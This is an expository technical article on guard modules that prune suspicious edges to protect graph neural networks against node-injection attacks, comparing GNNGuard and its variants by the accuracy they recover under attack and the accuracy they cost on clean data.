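# Guard modules for graph neural networks under node-injection attack: accuracy recovered and cost on clean data

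## Injected nodes, guards and how their effect is measured

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) joined by links (edges). It computes a representation of each node by repeatedly combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. It can then use that representation to predict a label for the node, such as the subject of a paper or whether an account is fraudulent. Using neighbours' features helps accuracy, but it also makes the model vulnerable to node-injection attacks. In such an attack, someone adds a few false nodes and connects them to honest ones, which can change the labels the model assigns to the honest nodes.

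A guard is a component that scores the edges of the input graph and removes or weakens suspicious ones before or while the model combines information from neighbouring nodes. Later studies often use GNNGuard, which compares the two nodes at the ends of each edge, as a baseline. Guards also discard some legitimate edges by mistake, so anyone using one needs to know how much accuracy it restores under attack and how much it reduces accuracy on clean data.

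### Classifying papers by their citations

Cora, a common small example, is a collection of 2,708 machine-learning papers joined by 5,429 citation links. Each paper is a node, and its 1,433 features record which words from a fixed list occur in it. Every paper belongs to one of seven subjects, which *Graph Signal Processing -- Part III* (2020) lists as case-based methods, genetic algorithms, neural networks, probabilistic methods, reinforcement learning, rule learning and theory. Predicting a paper's subject is a node classification task. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) gave their model the labels of only 20 papers per subject, together with the words and links of all the papers, and tested it on 1,000 others.

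A GNN works in layers. In each layer every node collects the current representations of its neighbours, merges them with its own and transforms the result, a step known as message passing. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, write it as

$$h_u^{(k)} = \sigma\big(W_k \cdot \rho(\{h_v^{(k-1)} : v \in N(u) \cup \{u\}\})\big)$$

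Here $h_u^{(k)}$ is the representation of node $u$ after layer $k$, starting from its raw features; $N(u)$ is the set of its neighbours; $\rho$ is a merging function, such as a mean or a sum; $W_k$ is a matrix of learned weights; and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) merges with a weighted sum in which neighbour $v$ has weight $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d$ is a node's number of links plus one. With two layers, a paper's predicted subject depends on its neighbours and their neighbours.

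In an invented example, each paper has a score for how strongly its words suggest neural networks (positive) or theory (negative), and a one-layer model labels a paper by the plain average of its own score and its neighbours' scores. An honest paper at 1.0 with neighbours at 1.0 and 0.4 averages 0.8, so the model labels it "neural networks". An attacker then adds a paper at −4.0 and links it to the honest one. The average drops to −0.4 and the label changes to "theory", although the honest paper's text and existing citations are unchanged. If the honest paper had twenty neighbours and the same starting average, the added paper would lower the average only to about 0.58, and the label would not change.

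Real attacks show the same dependence on the number of links. In *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, a common test bed for attacks and defences, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) ran an injection attack called TDGIA on Aminer, an academic network of 659,574 nodes. The attack targeted a graph attention network, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The network's accuracy fell from 59.88% to 42.40% on sparsely linked test nodes, but only from 75.76% to 75.03% on well-linked ones.

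In this literature, "graph classifier" nearly always means a model that classifies nodes. *PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) describes how models usually label whole graphs, for instance to predict a property of a molecule. The model computes a representation for every node, pools these into a single vector and turns that vector into a label. Kohli and Sikdar note that researchers have evaluated injection attacks predominantly on node-level tasks. In node classification, an injected node that has lost all its edges is harmless, because an isolated node has no effect on the others in a message-passing GNN. When a model pools nodes to label a whole graph, the isolated node's representation still enters the pooled vector unless the node is deleted too. Guards that only cut edges therefore need new tests before anyone applies them to whole-graph classification.

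### The attack and its budget

A node-injection attack adds new nodes, with features and edges of the attacker's choosing, and leaves all existing nodes and edges as they are. Without limits the attacker could simply drown the graph, so researchers define the attack by its budget. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, the budget has three parts:

- a maximum number of new nodes;
- a maximum number of edges for each new node, with at least one;
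- a permitted range for each feature, from the smallest to the largest value in the original data.

The range rule applies to each feature separately, so a false paper may combine hundreds of extreme but permitted values into a profile that no honest paper has. Other studies change or drop this limit. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022) uses yes-or-no features and caps how many of them a false node may have. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which aims for proofs that hold against any attacker within the budget, allows arbitrary features and limits only the number of false nodes and the edges per node.

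Budgets that look small by nodes can be large by edges. These are some that Chen and colleagues set, either against all test nodes or against 800 chosen ones:

| Graph and targets | New nodes | Edges allowed to each | Added nodes, % of original | Added edges, % of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, all test nodes | 60 | 20 | 2.24 | 23.31 |
| Citeseer (citations), all test nodes | 90 | 10 | 2.82 | 21.57 |
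| Computers (co-purchases), all test nodes | 300 | 150 | 2.18 | 18.30 |
| Computers, 800 nodes | 100 | 150 | 0.73 | 6.1 |
| Reddit, 800 nodes | 300 | 100 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Aminer, 800 nodes | 150 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

On Cora the attacker adds almost one edge for every four that already exist, and each false paper may have 20 links, while the average real paper has fewer than four. A check on the number of links alone might catch such nodes. Many attacks therefore follow a stricter rule. According to Lai and colleagues, they limit each false node to the average number of links in the clean graph, and a few insert a single node with a single edge. One of these still doubled the misclassification rate. An accuracy figure under injection attack therefore means little without the attacker's budget.

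An edge-modification attack, by contrast, adds or deletes edges between existing nodes, so the attacker needs some control over other people's data. Ju and colleagues give the example of a spammer on a social network, who cannot add or remove friendships among existing users but can open new accounts and link them to real ones. Recommender systems have the same weakness, since anyone can create fake accounts and rate items. So do citation networks when citations are treated as undirected links, as Kipf and Welling do, because a new paper then becomes a neighbour of every paper it cites without any action by the cited authors. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) also argues that modification requires permissions that a real attacker may not have.

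Injection is not always easy. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) attacks GNNs that use language models to process the text of each node. It assumes the attacker controls both the links and the text of the new nodes, and lists among its limitations that some applications may not allow this. One example is a network where the other party must accept each link.

Injection can also do more harm than modification. Chen and colleagues prove that, against a simplified GNN with no non-linear steps and no defence, the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best modification attack of equal or larger budget. For every edge that a modification attack would add between nodes $u$ and $v$, the injector places a new node between them and chooses its features so that the prediction for $u$ changes by the same amount. The injector can then adjust those features further to increase the damage. The comparison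 somewhat favours injection, because it counts one new node as equal to one changed edge, even though each new node in this construction brings two edges.

### When the attack happens and what the attacker knows

An evasion attack changes the graph after training, when the model is already in use, while a poisoning attack changes the training graph. Most of the evidence on guards against injection concerns evasion, partly because the defender then has a clean training graph to compare with the incoming one. A defender who watches only training accuracy might not notice poisoning. Chen and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora with randomly assigned labels, and it still reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training nodes.

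Evasion tests usually use inductive training, in which the test nodes and their edges are absent from the graph during training. Kipf and Welling's experiment was transductive, so the model trained with the test papers' words and links but not their labels. Transductive training makes defence unrealistically easy. Zheng and colleagues point to a 2020 competition in attacking and defending an academic graph, where defenders could memorise the original nodes and treat any others as injected. Inductive training is also closer to how such systems run, since new papers and users keep arriving.

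In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and its defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither the model nor the defence, but may have the graph and the training labels, and can often make a limited number of queries to the model. Black-box attackers commonly train a surrogate model to stand in for the victim and optimise the false nodes against it. Black-box attacks vary widely in how many queries they use. Kohli and Sikdar need one, which returns the model's outputs for the nodes, whereas Ju and colleagues query the model repeatedly as they build the attack. Ordinary black-box results do not show how well a guard works against an attacker who has worked out which guard is in place.

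Non-targeted attacks are designed to lower accuracy on all test nodes, while targeted attacks focus on a chosen set. Chen and colleagues choose 800 targets: the 200 nodes that the surrogate classifies most confidently, the 200 it classifies least confidently, and 400 at random. Accuracy on such a set can differ from ordinary test accuracy even without an attack, so accuracy on all test nodes before an attack is not comparable with accuracy on the targets after it.

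### Homophily and similarity

Most guards use homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to have similar features or the same label, to detect false edges. For example, neural-network papers mostly cite other neural-network papers. One measure of label homophily is the share of edges that join two nodes with the same label. Chen and colleagues report 0.81 for Cora, 0.77 for Computers and 0.65 for Arxiv, a larger citation graph.

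A guard cannot use the labels of the test nodes, which are what the model has to predict, so it compares features. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity,

$$\mathrm{sim}(x_u, x_v) = \frac{x_u \cdot x_v}{\|x_u\|\,\|x_v\|}$$

which is 1 when two feature vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For plain word lists it cannot fall below 0. Zheng and colleagues rescale features to lie roughly between −1 and 1, and then negative values do occur, so a cut-off that suits one version of Cora may not suit another.

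One graph can have higher label homophily than another but lower feature homophily. Chen and colleagues compared each node's features with the combined features of its neighbours and found an average similarity of 0.86 on Arxiv and 0.31 on Computers, although Computers has the higher label homophily. On a graph like Computers, many useful edges join products whose features are not very similar, so a guard that relies on features risks cutting those edges.

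Similarity is useful against injection because an attacker who cares only about damage tends to give false nodes features unlike those of their targets. In the construction above, Chen and colleagues prove that the similarity between a false node and its target never rises as the attacker optimises the features.

### Recovered share, clean cost and the features-only floor

Two numbers describe what a guard does. The recovered share is the fraction of the accuracy lost to an attack that the guard restores:

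$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{guarded accuracy under attack} - \text{undefended accuracy under attack}}{\text{undefended clean accuracy} - \text{undefended accuracy under attack}}$$

"Clean" means on the graph without any attack. A value of 1 means that the guard makes good the whole loss, and 0 that it makes no difference; a guard that makes things worse gets a negative value. The clean cost is the price on an ordinary day, in percentage points:

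$$\text{clean cost} = \text{undefended clean accuracy} - \text{guarded clean accuracy}$$

It too can be negative, if removing edges happens to help.

On Cora, Chen and colleagues' undefended GCN scores 84.99% on the clean graph and averages 36.62% over their attacks. With GNNGuard, the scores are 83.58% and 64.96%. The recovered share is therefore (64.96 − 36.62) / (84.99 − 36.62), or about 59%, and GNNGuard lowers clean accuracy by 1.41 points. The average covers very different attacks, so the share against any one of them may be far higher or lower. The ratio is also unreliable when the attack does little harm. On the well-linked Aminer nodes, where the loss was 0.73 points, a chance gain of 0.3 points would count as a recovered share of 41%.

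The accuracy of a features-only classifier, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain neural network), helps readers interpret both numbers. The classifier ignores all edges, so injected neighbours cannot harm it. A guarded GNN should score at least as high under attack, since otherwise ignoring the graph would give better accuracy. On Cora, Chen and colleagues' MLP scores 61.75%. Under attack, the undefended GCN scores 25 points lower and the guarded one only about three points higher.

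On Cora, replacing the GCN with the MLP would give a recovered share of 52%, close to the guard's 59%, but it would lower clean accuracy by 23 points instead of 1.41. The guard's main advantage over the MLP there is therefore its accuracy when there is no attack. The gap between the MLP and the graph models is much smaller on Computers, where the models that Chen and colleagues tested average 92.25% on clean data and the MLP reaches 84.14%. Using the graph adds about eight points, so an attack that lowers a typical guarded model's accuracy by more than that leaves it less accurate than the MLP, which does not use the edges.

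## How a guard scores and removes edges

GNNGuard gives more weight to edges between similar nodes and cuts edges between nodes that look unrelated. Zhang and Zitnik (2020) designed it in *GNNGUARD* to defend against edge-modification attacks, because earlier studies had found that the most damaging ones add edges between nodes with different features and labels. They also assumed poisoning, so their model trains on the attacked graph. The calculation depends on neither assumption. The guard can compare an injected node with its neighbor as it would any other connected pair, even when the edge between them is added after training.

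### GNNGuard step by step

At each layer, GNNGuard computes a weight for each edge, and the model multiplies the neighbour's message by that weight before combining it with the others. The calculation at layer $k$ starts with $s_{uv}^{(k)}$, the cosine similarity of the two nodes' current representations. At the first layer, the representations are the raw features, so two papers score highly if they use many of the same words. At the second layer, they are the first layer's outputs, which already mix each paper's words with those of its neighbours.

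The guard then turns the similarities into importance weights by comparing each neighbour with the others around the same node:

$$\alpha_{uv}^{(k)} = \frac{s_{uv}^{(k)}}{\sum_{w \in N(u)} s_{uw}^{(k)}} \cdot \frac{n_u}{n_u + 1} \quad (v \neq u), \qquad \alpha_{uu}^{(k)} = \frac{1}{n_u + 1}$$

Here $n_u$ is the number of neighbours with nonzero similarity to $u$. The second expression is the weight on the node itself, which is a half with one such neighbour, a quarter with three, and about 5% with twenty. If there are none, the weight is 1 and the model classifies the node from its own features alone.

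Similarity is the same in both directions, but importance is not. If a paper with two neighbours cites a survey with a hundred, the edge may carry a third of the total weight for the paper and only 1% for the survey. GNNGuard uses both values to decide whether to keep the edge. It combines them with two learned numbers, $a$ and $b$, and a sigmoid function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

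$$p_{uv}^{(k)} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(a\,\alpha_{uv}^{(k)} + b\,\alpha_{vu}^{(k)}\big), \qquad \hat\alpha_{uv}^{(k)} = \begin{cases} \alpha_{uv}^{(k)} & \text{if } p_{uv}^{(k)} \geq P_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Zhang and Zitnik set the threshold $P_0$ to 0.5. They call $p$ a pruning probability, although a high value keeps the edge.

A sigmoid equals 0.5 exactly when its input is 0, so whether the guard prunes an edge depends only on the sign of $a\,\alpha_{uv} + b\,\alpha_{vu}$. If $a$ and $b$ are both positive, the guard can prune only edges with a negative importance weight. On plain word lists, where no cosine is negative, it therefore prunes nothing at the first layer. If $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs, the decision depends on the ratio of the two importance weights. The pair's similarity cancels out of that ratio, except for its contribution to the neighbourhood totals.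 Adding a constant inside the sigmoid would let the guard prune edges because their weights are low.

Pruning changes the graph from one layer to the next, which can make training unstable if many edges disappear at once. GNNGuard therefore blends each layer's weights with those of the layer before:

$$\omega_{uv}^{(k)} = \beta\,\omega_{uv}^{(k-1)} + (1 - \beta)\,\hat\alpha_{uv}^{(k)}$$

The memory coefficient $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. The model learns it during training, except at the first layer, where it is 0. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and an edge has weight 0.3 at the first layer, the edge still has weight 0.15 at the second layer even if the guard prunes it there. An edge that the guard prunes at the first layer can also regain some weight at the second, so pruning in the published design is not always final.

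Finally, the model uses these weights when it merges the messages:

$$h_u^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{UPD}\Big(\omega_{uu}^{(k)} h_u^{(k)},\ \mathrm{AGG}\big(\{\omega_{uv}^{(k)} m_{uv}^{(k)} : v \in N(u)\}\big)\Big)$$

The message $m_{uv}$ from $v$ to $u$, the merging function AGG and the update function UPD all come from the original GNN, so the guard is easy to add to different models. Zhang and Zitnik tested it with five.

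### A toy example

In an example with invented numbers, a target node has features (1, 0). A one-layer model averages these features with those of the node's neighbours, then subtracts the second coordinate from the first. A positive result gives the correct label. The target has three honest neighbours, and an attacker injects a fourth with features (−1, 3). The guard prunes every edge between nodes whose features have a cosine similarity of 0 or below, then applies GNNGuard's normalisation, without learned pruning or memory.

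| Node | Features | First minus second coordinate | Cosine with target | Weight in plain mean | Weight with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (1, 0) | 1.0 | – | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| Honest neighbour | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.259 |
| Honest neighbour | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.252 |
| Honest neighbour | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.239 |
| Injected neighbour | (−1, 3) | −4.0 | −0.32 | 0.20 | 0 |

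Before the attack, the plain mean of the four honest nodes gives a margin of 0.70. The injected node lowers the margin to −0.24, which changes the label. The guard removes the injected node's edge because the node's cosine, −0.32, is below the threshold. The other three neighbours then share three quarters of the weight, and the margin returns to about 0.70.

A guard that sets low cosines to zero before normalising avoids two problems. If the guard normalised without pruning first, the injected node would get a weight of about −0.10. This negative weight would reverse its message and raise the margin to 1.14. That helps the target here, but a neighbour should not be able to strengthen a prediction by being unlike the node. The division also becomes unstable when positive and negative cosines nearly cancel.

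### What each part contributes

Zhang and Zitnik removed parts of GNNGuard in turn to see how much each one helped. They used part of ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of computer-science papers, with 31,971 papers and 40 subjects. The attack, Nettack, changed as many edges of each target paper as the paper had to begin with, and the model then trained on the altered graph. These are the accuracies on the targets for five GNN designs:

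| Model | No defence | GNNGuard without pruning | GNNGuard without memory | Full GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 23.5% | 35.0% | 40.5% | 42.5% |
| GAT (graph attention network) | 21.0% | 31.5% | 47.5% | 52.0% |
| GIN | 31.5% | 54.0% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| JK-Net | 33.5% | 56.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| GraphSAINT | 24.5% | 30.5% | 36.0% | 37.5% |

For the GCN, weighting the edges without pruning any raises accuracy by 11.5 points, and pruning adds another 7.5. Pruning matters more for the graph attention network, where it adds 20.5 points. Lowering the weights doesn't undo all the damage because cosine similarity ignores the length of a feature vector, so a neighbour with a small weight and very large features can still shift the weighted sum over neighbours.

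Memory raises accuracy by 1 to 4.5 percentage points. The evidence for this gain is thin, because each figure comes from only 200 classifications (40 target papers over five repetitions). The GCN's gain, from 40.5% to 42.5%, is a difference of four classifications. Zhang and Zitnik also report that results varied less between runs with memory, which fits its purpose of steadying training.

With the full guard, the GCN still misclassifies more than half of the targets, all of which were classified correctly before the attack. The false neighbours in this test were real papers with ordinary features. An injector who ignores similarity usually produces neighbours with more unusual features, so the ablation shows which parts of the guard matter but does not predict its accuracy against injection.

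In one example from the same graph, a paper on a peer-to-peer network architecture had four citation links, and an undefended GIN trained on the clean graph assigned it to internet technology with a confidence of 0.536. Nettack then added four links to unrelated papers on artificial intelligence. After retraining on the altered graph, the GIN assigned the paper to artificial intelligence with a confidence of 0.201, which can be the highest score among 40 subjects. With GNNGuard, a GIN trained on the same altered graph assigned the correct label with a confidence of 0.489.

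### Filtering once or at every layer

A simpler design cleans the graph once and passes the result to an ordinary GNN. GCN-Jaccard, which Zhang and Zitnik call GNN-Jaccard, removes every edge whose two nodes' features have a Jaccard similarity below a chosen cut-off. For two papers, this similarity is the number of words they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one paper has 18 listed words, another has 20, and they share 4, their Jaccard similarity is 4/34, or about 0.12. Their cosine similarity is about 0.21, so each measure needs its own cut-off.

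GCN-SVD also filters once, but it ignores features. It writes the graph as an adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each pair of linked nodes and a 0 for every other pair, and splits this matrix into components with a singular value decomposition. It keeps only the largest components:

$$A \approx U_r \Sigma_r V_r^{\top}$$

Here $r$ is the number of components that remain. Large components describe broad patterns, such as groups of papers that cite each other, while edge-modification attacks mostly disturb the small ones. The result is a table of fractional weights for nearly every pair of nodes, including unlinked pairs, so it can take far more memory than the original graph. Zhang and Zitnik point out that the method was designed specifically to resist Nettack. Another disadvantage against injection is that it does not use the features that usually make a false node stand out.

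In Zhang and Zitnik's tests with a GCN, Nettack reduced accuracy on the target papers in Cora to 25.0%. GCN-SVD raised it to 47.5%, GCN-Jaccard to 52.5% and GNNGuard to 70.5%. On ogbn-arxiv, where features are numerical and word overlap is unavailable, GCN-SVD did better than GCN-Jaccard (37.0% against 30.5%), and GNNGuard reached 42.5%. Besides filtering at every layer, GNNGuard uses a different similarity measure from GCN-Jaccard and reweights the edges it keeps, so these comparisons do not show that filtering at every layer is better in itself.

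Repeating the filter at later layers can help if learned representations reveal that two papers belong to different subjects even though they share common words. But when a false neighbour survives the first layer, its features mix with the target's in both nodes' representations. The two then tend to look more alike at the second layer, so the guard is less likely to separate them. For injected nodes, comparing raw features is therefore probably the most useful check.

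The same cut-off can also have different effects at different layers. Many GNNs set negative values to zero between layers, so no cosine can be negative after that step, and a cut-off of 0 removes only edges between nodes whose representations have no nonzero dimensions in common. A guard that filters once needs only one cut-off, and someone can inspect its list of removed edges before the model runs.

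### Fixed thresholds in EGNNGuard and RGAT

Chen and colleagues built two guards that keep GNNGuard's comparison but drop most of its other parts. The first, Efficient GNNGuard (EGNNGuard), has no learned pruning or memory. It removes every edge whose cosine similarity does not exceed a fixed threshold $\tau$, normalises the remaining similarities within each neighbourhood, and gives the node itself a weight based on the number of neighbours left.

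Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to trust a fixed threshold. They analyse an injection attack that starts from an edge-modification attack and then optimises the features of its false nodes. They prove that a guard can make this attack no more harmful than the original modification if it cuts every edge whose similarity is at or below the lowest similarity between linked nodes in the clean graph. For a graph whose linked nodes are all reasonably similar, they suggest that a threshold of 0 is enough.

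The proof assumes a simplified GNN and features that encode each node's label perfectly. With seven classes, as in Cora, such features give two nodes of different classes a cosine similarity of −1/6. About a fifth of Cora's edges join papers on different subjects, so the lowest similarity between linked papers would be −1/6, and a threshold of 0 would cut all of those edges. Losing them might do little harm, or even help, but the theorem does not cover a threshold of 0. On real graphs, the threshold needs to be tested.

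Their other guard, the Robust Graph Attention Network (RGAT), puts the same test into the attention mechanism of a graph attention network, in place of the learned weights:

$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{\mathbb{1}\{\mathrm{sim}(x_u, x_v) \geq \tau\}}{\sum_{w \in N(u) \cup \{u\}} \mathbb{1}\{\mathrm{sim}(x_u, x_w) \geq \tau\}}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. As printed, the formula gives every neighbour that passes the same weight, so the model takes a plain mean over the node and those neighbours. In the toy example this gives a margin of exactly 0.70. RGAT also adds layer normalisation, which rescales the representations between layers to keep them stable.

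EGNNGuard keeps an edge if its similarity is greater than $\tau$, while RGAT also keeps it if the similarity equals $\tau$. This matters for raw word features, where cosine similarity is never below 0 and is exactly 0 for two papers with no words in common. With $\tau = 0$, EGNNGuard cuts the edge between two such papers, but RGAT would cut no edges.

### A problem with EGNNGuard's softmax

The printed formula for EGNNGuard prunes an edge by setting its score to 0, then applies a softmax, which replaces each score with its exponential and divides by the total. Because the exponential of 0 is 1, the formula, taken literally, gives pruned edges some weight again.

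In the toy example, the injected node has a score of 0 after pruning, the target's own score is 0.20, and the honest neighbours score between 0.26 and 0.28. The softmax still gives the injected node about 16% of the total weight, compared with 20% in the plain mean. That is enough to keep the margin negative, at about −0.07, so the label is still wrong.

Code for the original GNNGuard avoids this. The versions in GRB, the software library of Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, and AutoGL, a general library for graph learning, drop the zero entries first and apply the exponential only to the remaining weights, so a pruned edge gets zero weight. EGNNGuard's reported results suggest that it also works this way in practice. Its average accuracy under attack on Cora is 64.27%, less than one percentage point below GNNGuard's, which would be surprising if pruned nodes kept most of their influence.

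An implementation of EGNNGuard written from the formula should remove pruned edges before the softmax or set their scores to minus infinity. A test on a small graph can confirm that the final weight of these edges is zero. The same check applies to the ready-made EGNNGuard model in *GIA-HAO*, LFhase's code repository for Chen and colleagues' experiments.

### What the available code runs

GRB and AutoGL differ from the published GNNGuard in other ways too. They set every cosine below 0.1 to 0 before normalising, a cut-off that does not appear in the formulas above. They also include the learned pruning step, with its threshold of 0.5, but leave it off by default. Even when it is on, the code converts the pruning decisions into plain numbers that carry no gradient, so training never changes $a$ and $b$ from their initial values.

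Neither version uses the layer-wise memory. GRB has no term for it, and the line for it in AutoGL is disabled. Each layer instead receives the pruned graph from the previous layer, so an edge removed at the first layer never returns.

The exponential also evens out the weights of the surviving edges. Their normalised weights lie between 0 and 1, so the exponentials lie between 1 and about 2.7. In the toy example, the three honest neighbours get 1.41, 1.40 and 1.38, and the target itself gets 1.28. In larger neighbourhoods, the normalised weights are smaller, so the exponentials are even closer to 1. An edge's similarity therefore hardly matters once it has passed the cut-off, and the guard works almost like RGAT's plain mean.

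In these libraries, "GNNGuard" means something close to EGNNGuard with a threshold of 0.1. Later studies that use GNNGuard as a baseline may therefore have tested this simpler version. Chen and colleagues' study may be one of them, since LFhase lists GRB among the main libraries for their experiments. Anyone reporting a GNNGuard result should state the threshold, whether learned pruning was on, and whether the code included memory.

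### Features and computation

According to Zhang and Zitnik, scoring the edges takes time proportional to the number of edges multiplied by the length of the representations, with a smaller memory requirement per edge. The guarded model should therefore scale like the GNN it protects. The versions in GRB and AutoGL do not scale this way, because they compute the similarity of every pair of nodes and then keep only the pairs joined by an edge.

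Comparing every pair of nodes in Cora produces about 7.3 million similarities, more than a thousand for every edge, which is wasteful but possible. For Aminer, the full table would have about 435 billion entries and take up 1.7 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Chen and colleagues wrote EGNNGuard to avoid this by comparing only nodes that share an edge. The graph library GreatX also offers a version of GNNGuard that scores edges one by one, with a default threshold of 0.1.

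| Guard | When it filters | What it needs from the data | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN-Jaccard | Once, before the model | Yes-or-no features, such as word lists | One comparison per edge |
| GCN-SVD | Once, before the model | Links only | Decomposition of the adjacency matrix, with a dense result |
| GNNGuard | At every layer | Features that are similar across honest edges | One comparison per edge as published; every pair of nodes in GRB and AutoGL |
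| EGNNGuard | At every layer | Features that are similar across honest edges, and a threshold | One comparison per edge |
| RGAT | At every layer | Features that are similar across honest edges, and a threshold | One comparison per edge, inside the attention mechanism |

EGNNGuard or RGAT is the more practical starting point for a large graph that constantly receives new nodes, because GCN-SVD would have to repeat or update its decomposition as the graph changed. GCN-Jaccard remains a reasonable choice when the node features are word lists and the operator cannot alter the model.

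In some graphs, nodes have no useful features or normally link to nodes unlike themselves. For these graphs, Zhang and Zitnik replace the representations in the cosine formula with counts of the small patterns, called graphlets, that surround each node. Two nodes then count as similar if they occupy similar positions in the graph, such as the corner of a triangle. On an artificial graph of 1,000 nodes labeled by structural role, Nettack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.4% to 38.5%, and the adapted guard raised it to 71.5%.

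That test used a graph whose structure completely determined the labels, so it shows the best case for this approach. It also included no injected nodes. An attacker who injects nodes chooses all their links and changes the patterns around each target by attaching nodes to it, and so has some control over the counts that the guard compares.

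## Measuring the accuracy a guard recovers

Zhang and Zitnik tested GNNGuard only against poisoning attacks that change edges, so their results do not measure how much accuracy it recovers after node injection. Some of these results still give a valid recovered share, and they show how much that share depends on the graph and the strength of the attack.

### Recovery from poisoned edges

Mettack, the non-targeted attack in these tests, lowers accuracy across the whole test set. It treats the graph as something to optimise, estimating how each edge change would alter the errors of a model trained on the changed graph. Zhang and Zitnik usually let it change one edge for every five in the graph. On Cora, this reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.6% to 57.8%, and GNNGuard raised it to 71.4%. GNNGuard therefore recovered (71.4 − 57.8) / (82.6 − 57.8), or about 55%, of the lost accuracy.

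With GIN, another GNN design, the recovered share is 55% on Cora, 91% on Citeseer, 26% on ogbn-arxiv and 19% on a graph of interacting proteins, where the task is to predict which diseases a protein may cause. Cora and Citeseer have yes-or-no word features, while the other two have numerical ones. Cosine similarity may separate unrelated nodes less well on numerical features, but four graphs are too few to establish that.

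Zhang and Zitnik also varied the strength of the attack on the GCN on Cora:

| Edges changed | No defence | With GNNGuard | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.1% | 77.6% | 9% |
| 10% | 71.6% | 74.9% | 30% |
| 15% | 65.1% | 73.9% | 50% |
| 20% | 57.8% | 71.4% | 55% |
| 25% | 53.1% | 72.9% | 67% |

The undefended model loses 24 points of accuracy between the weakest attack and the strongest, while the guarded model's accuracy varies by about six. The share recovered rises mainly because there is more lost accuracy to recover. The guarded model also scores 1.5 points higher at 25% than at 20%, probably by chance. A change of that size would move the share in the 5% row by 27 percentage points, so that row is weak evidence of how well the guard works.

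GNNGuard's lead over simpler filtering is also small here. With GIN on Cora under Mettack, GNNGuard reached 72.2% and GCN-Jaccard's one-off filter reached 70.2%. In the targeted test with the same model and graph, GNNGuard led by 27 points.

### Why the targeted results cannot be used

Zhang and Zitnik's targeted results list a "no attack" accuracy beside the accuracy under attack, but the two figures cover different nodes. The "no attack" figure is accuracy over the whole test set. The attack figures cover 40 target nodes, all chosen from those the model classified correctly: the 10 it classified most confidently, the 10 least confidently and 20 at random. Accuracy on these 40 nodes before the attack was therefore 100%.

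Combining the two overstates how much accuracy the guard recovers. For the GCN on Cora, accuracy is 82.6% with no attack, 25.0% under Nettack and 70.5% with GNNGuard, which would give a recovered share of 79%. With the correct starting point of 100%, the share is 61%. On Citeseer, the correct share is about 66%, but recovery would seem complete because the GCN's "no attack" figure is 72.1% and its guarded figure is 72.0%.

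Some guarded scores are even higher than the "no attack" figure. When Nettack changed only the edges of the target's neighbours, GIN with GNNGuard scored 84.5% on the Citeseer targets, while its "no attack" accuracy was 72.5%. The guard did not improve on the clean graph there and still left about one target in six misclassified. Zhang and Zitnik's statement that GNNGuard restores accuracy to a level comparable to no attack rests on comparing guarded scores with the "no attack" figures, so the targeted results do not support it.

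### A common test for injection attacks

Zheng and colleagues object to poisoning tests of this kind for a different reason. Defenders who have the original graph can simply train on it. Without it, they have nothing to compare the altered graph with, so requiring the changes to be unnoticeable means little. Their Graph Robustness Benchmark (GRB) therefore uses evasion attacks and inductive training.

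The injection attacks in the benchmark are black-box, and their budget has the three parts described earlier. Zheng and colleagues took these parts from the 2020 competition and found that changing the budget altered how much damage the attacks did but hardly changed the ranking of the methods.

The benchmark contains five graphs:

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Features per node | Classes | Average links, easy / medium / hard targets |
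|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 2,680 | 5,148 | 302 | 7 | 1.5 / 3.0 / 5.2 |
| Citeseer (citations) | 3,191 | 4,172 | 768 | 6 | 1.0 / 1.7 / 3.8 |
| Flickr (images) | 89,250 | 449,878 | 500 | 7 | 5.0 / 6.0 / 11.0 |
| Reddit (posts) | 232,965 | 11,606,919 | 602 | 41 | 29.2 / 68.4 / 151.0 |
| Aminer (citations) | 659,574 | 2,878,577 | 100 | 18 | 2.0 / 5.1 / 13.3 |

"Easy" means easy to attack. Zheng and colleagues excluded the 5% of nodes with the fewest links and the 5% with the most, divided the rest into three equal groups by number of links, and drew test nodes from each group. This version of Cora also differs from the one Zhang and Zitnik used. It has no duplicate papers and uses numerical text features instead of the 1,433 yes-or-no word features, so accuracy figures from the two versions are not directly comparable.

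The strongest attack on Aminer in the benchmark is TDGIA. As *TDGIA* (2021) describes it, the attack works in two steps. It first scores existing nodes by how vulnerable their position in the graph makes them and links the false nodes to the most vulnerable ones. It then optimises the false nodes' features to cause as many errors as possible. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the first step in their own variant, ATDGIA:

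$$s_u = (1 - p_u)\cdot \mathbb{1}\{\text{label of } u \text{ not yet changed}\}\cdot\left(\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{b\,d_u}} + \frac{0.1}{d_u}\right)$$

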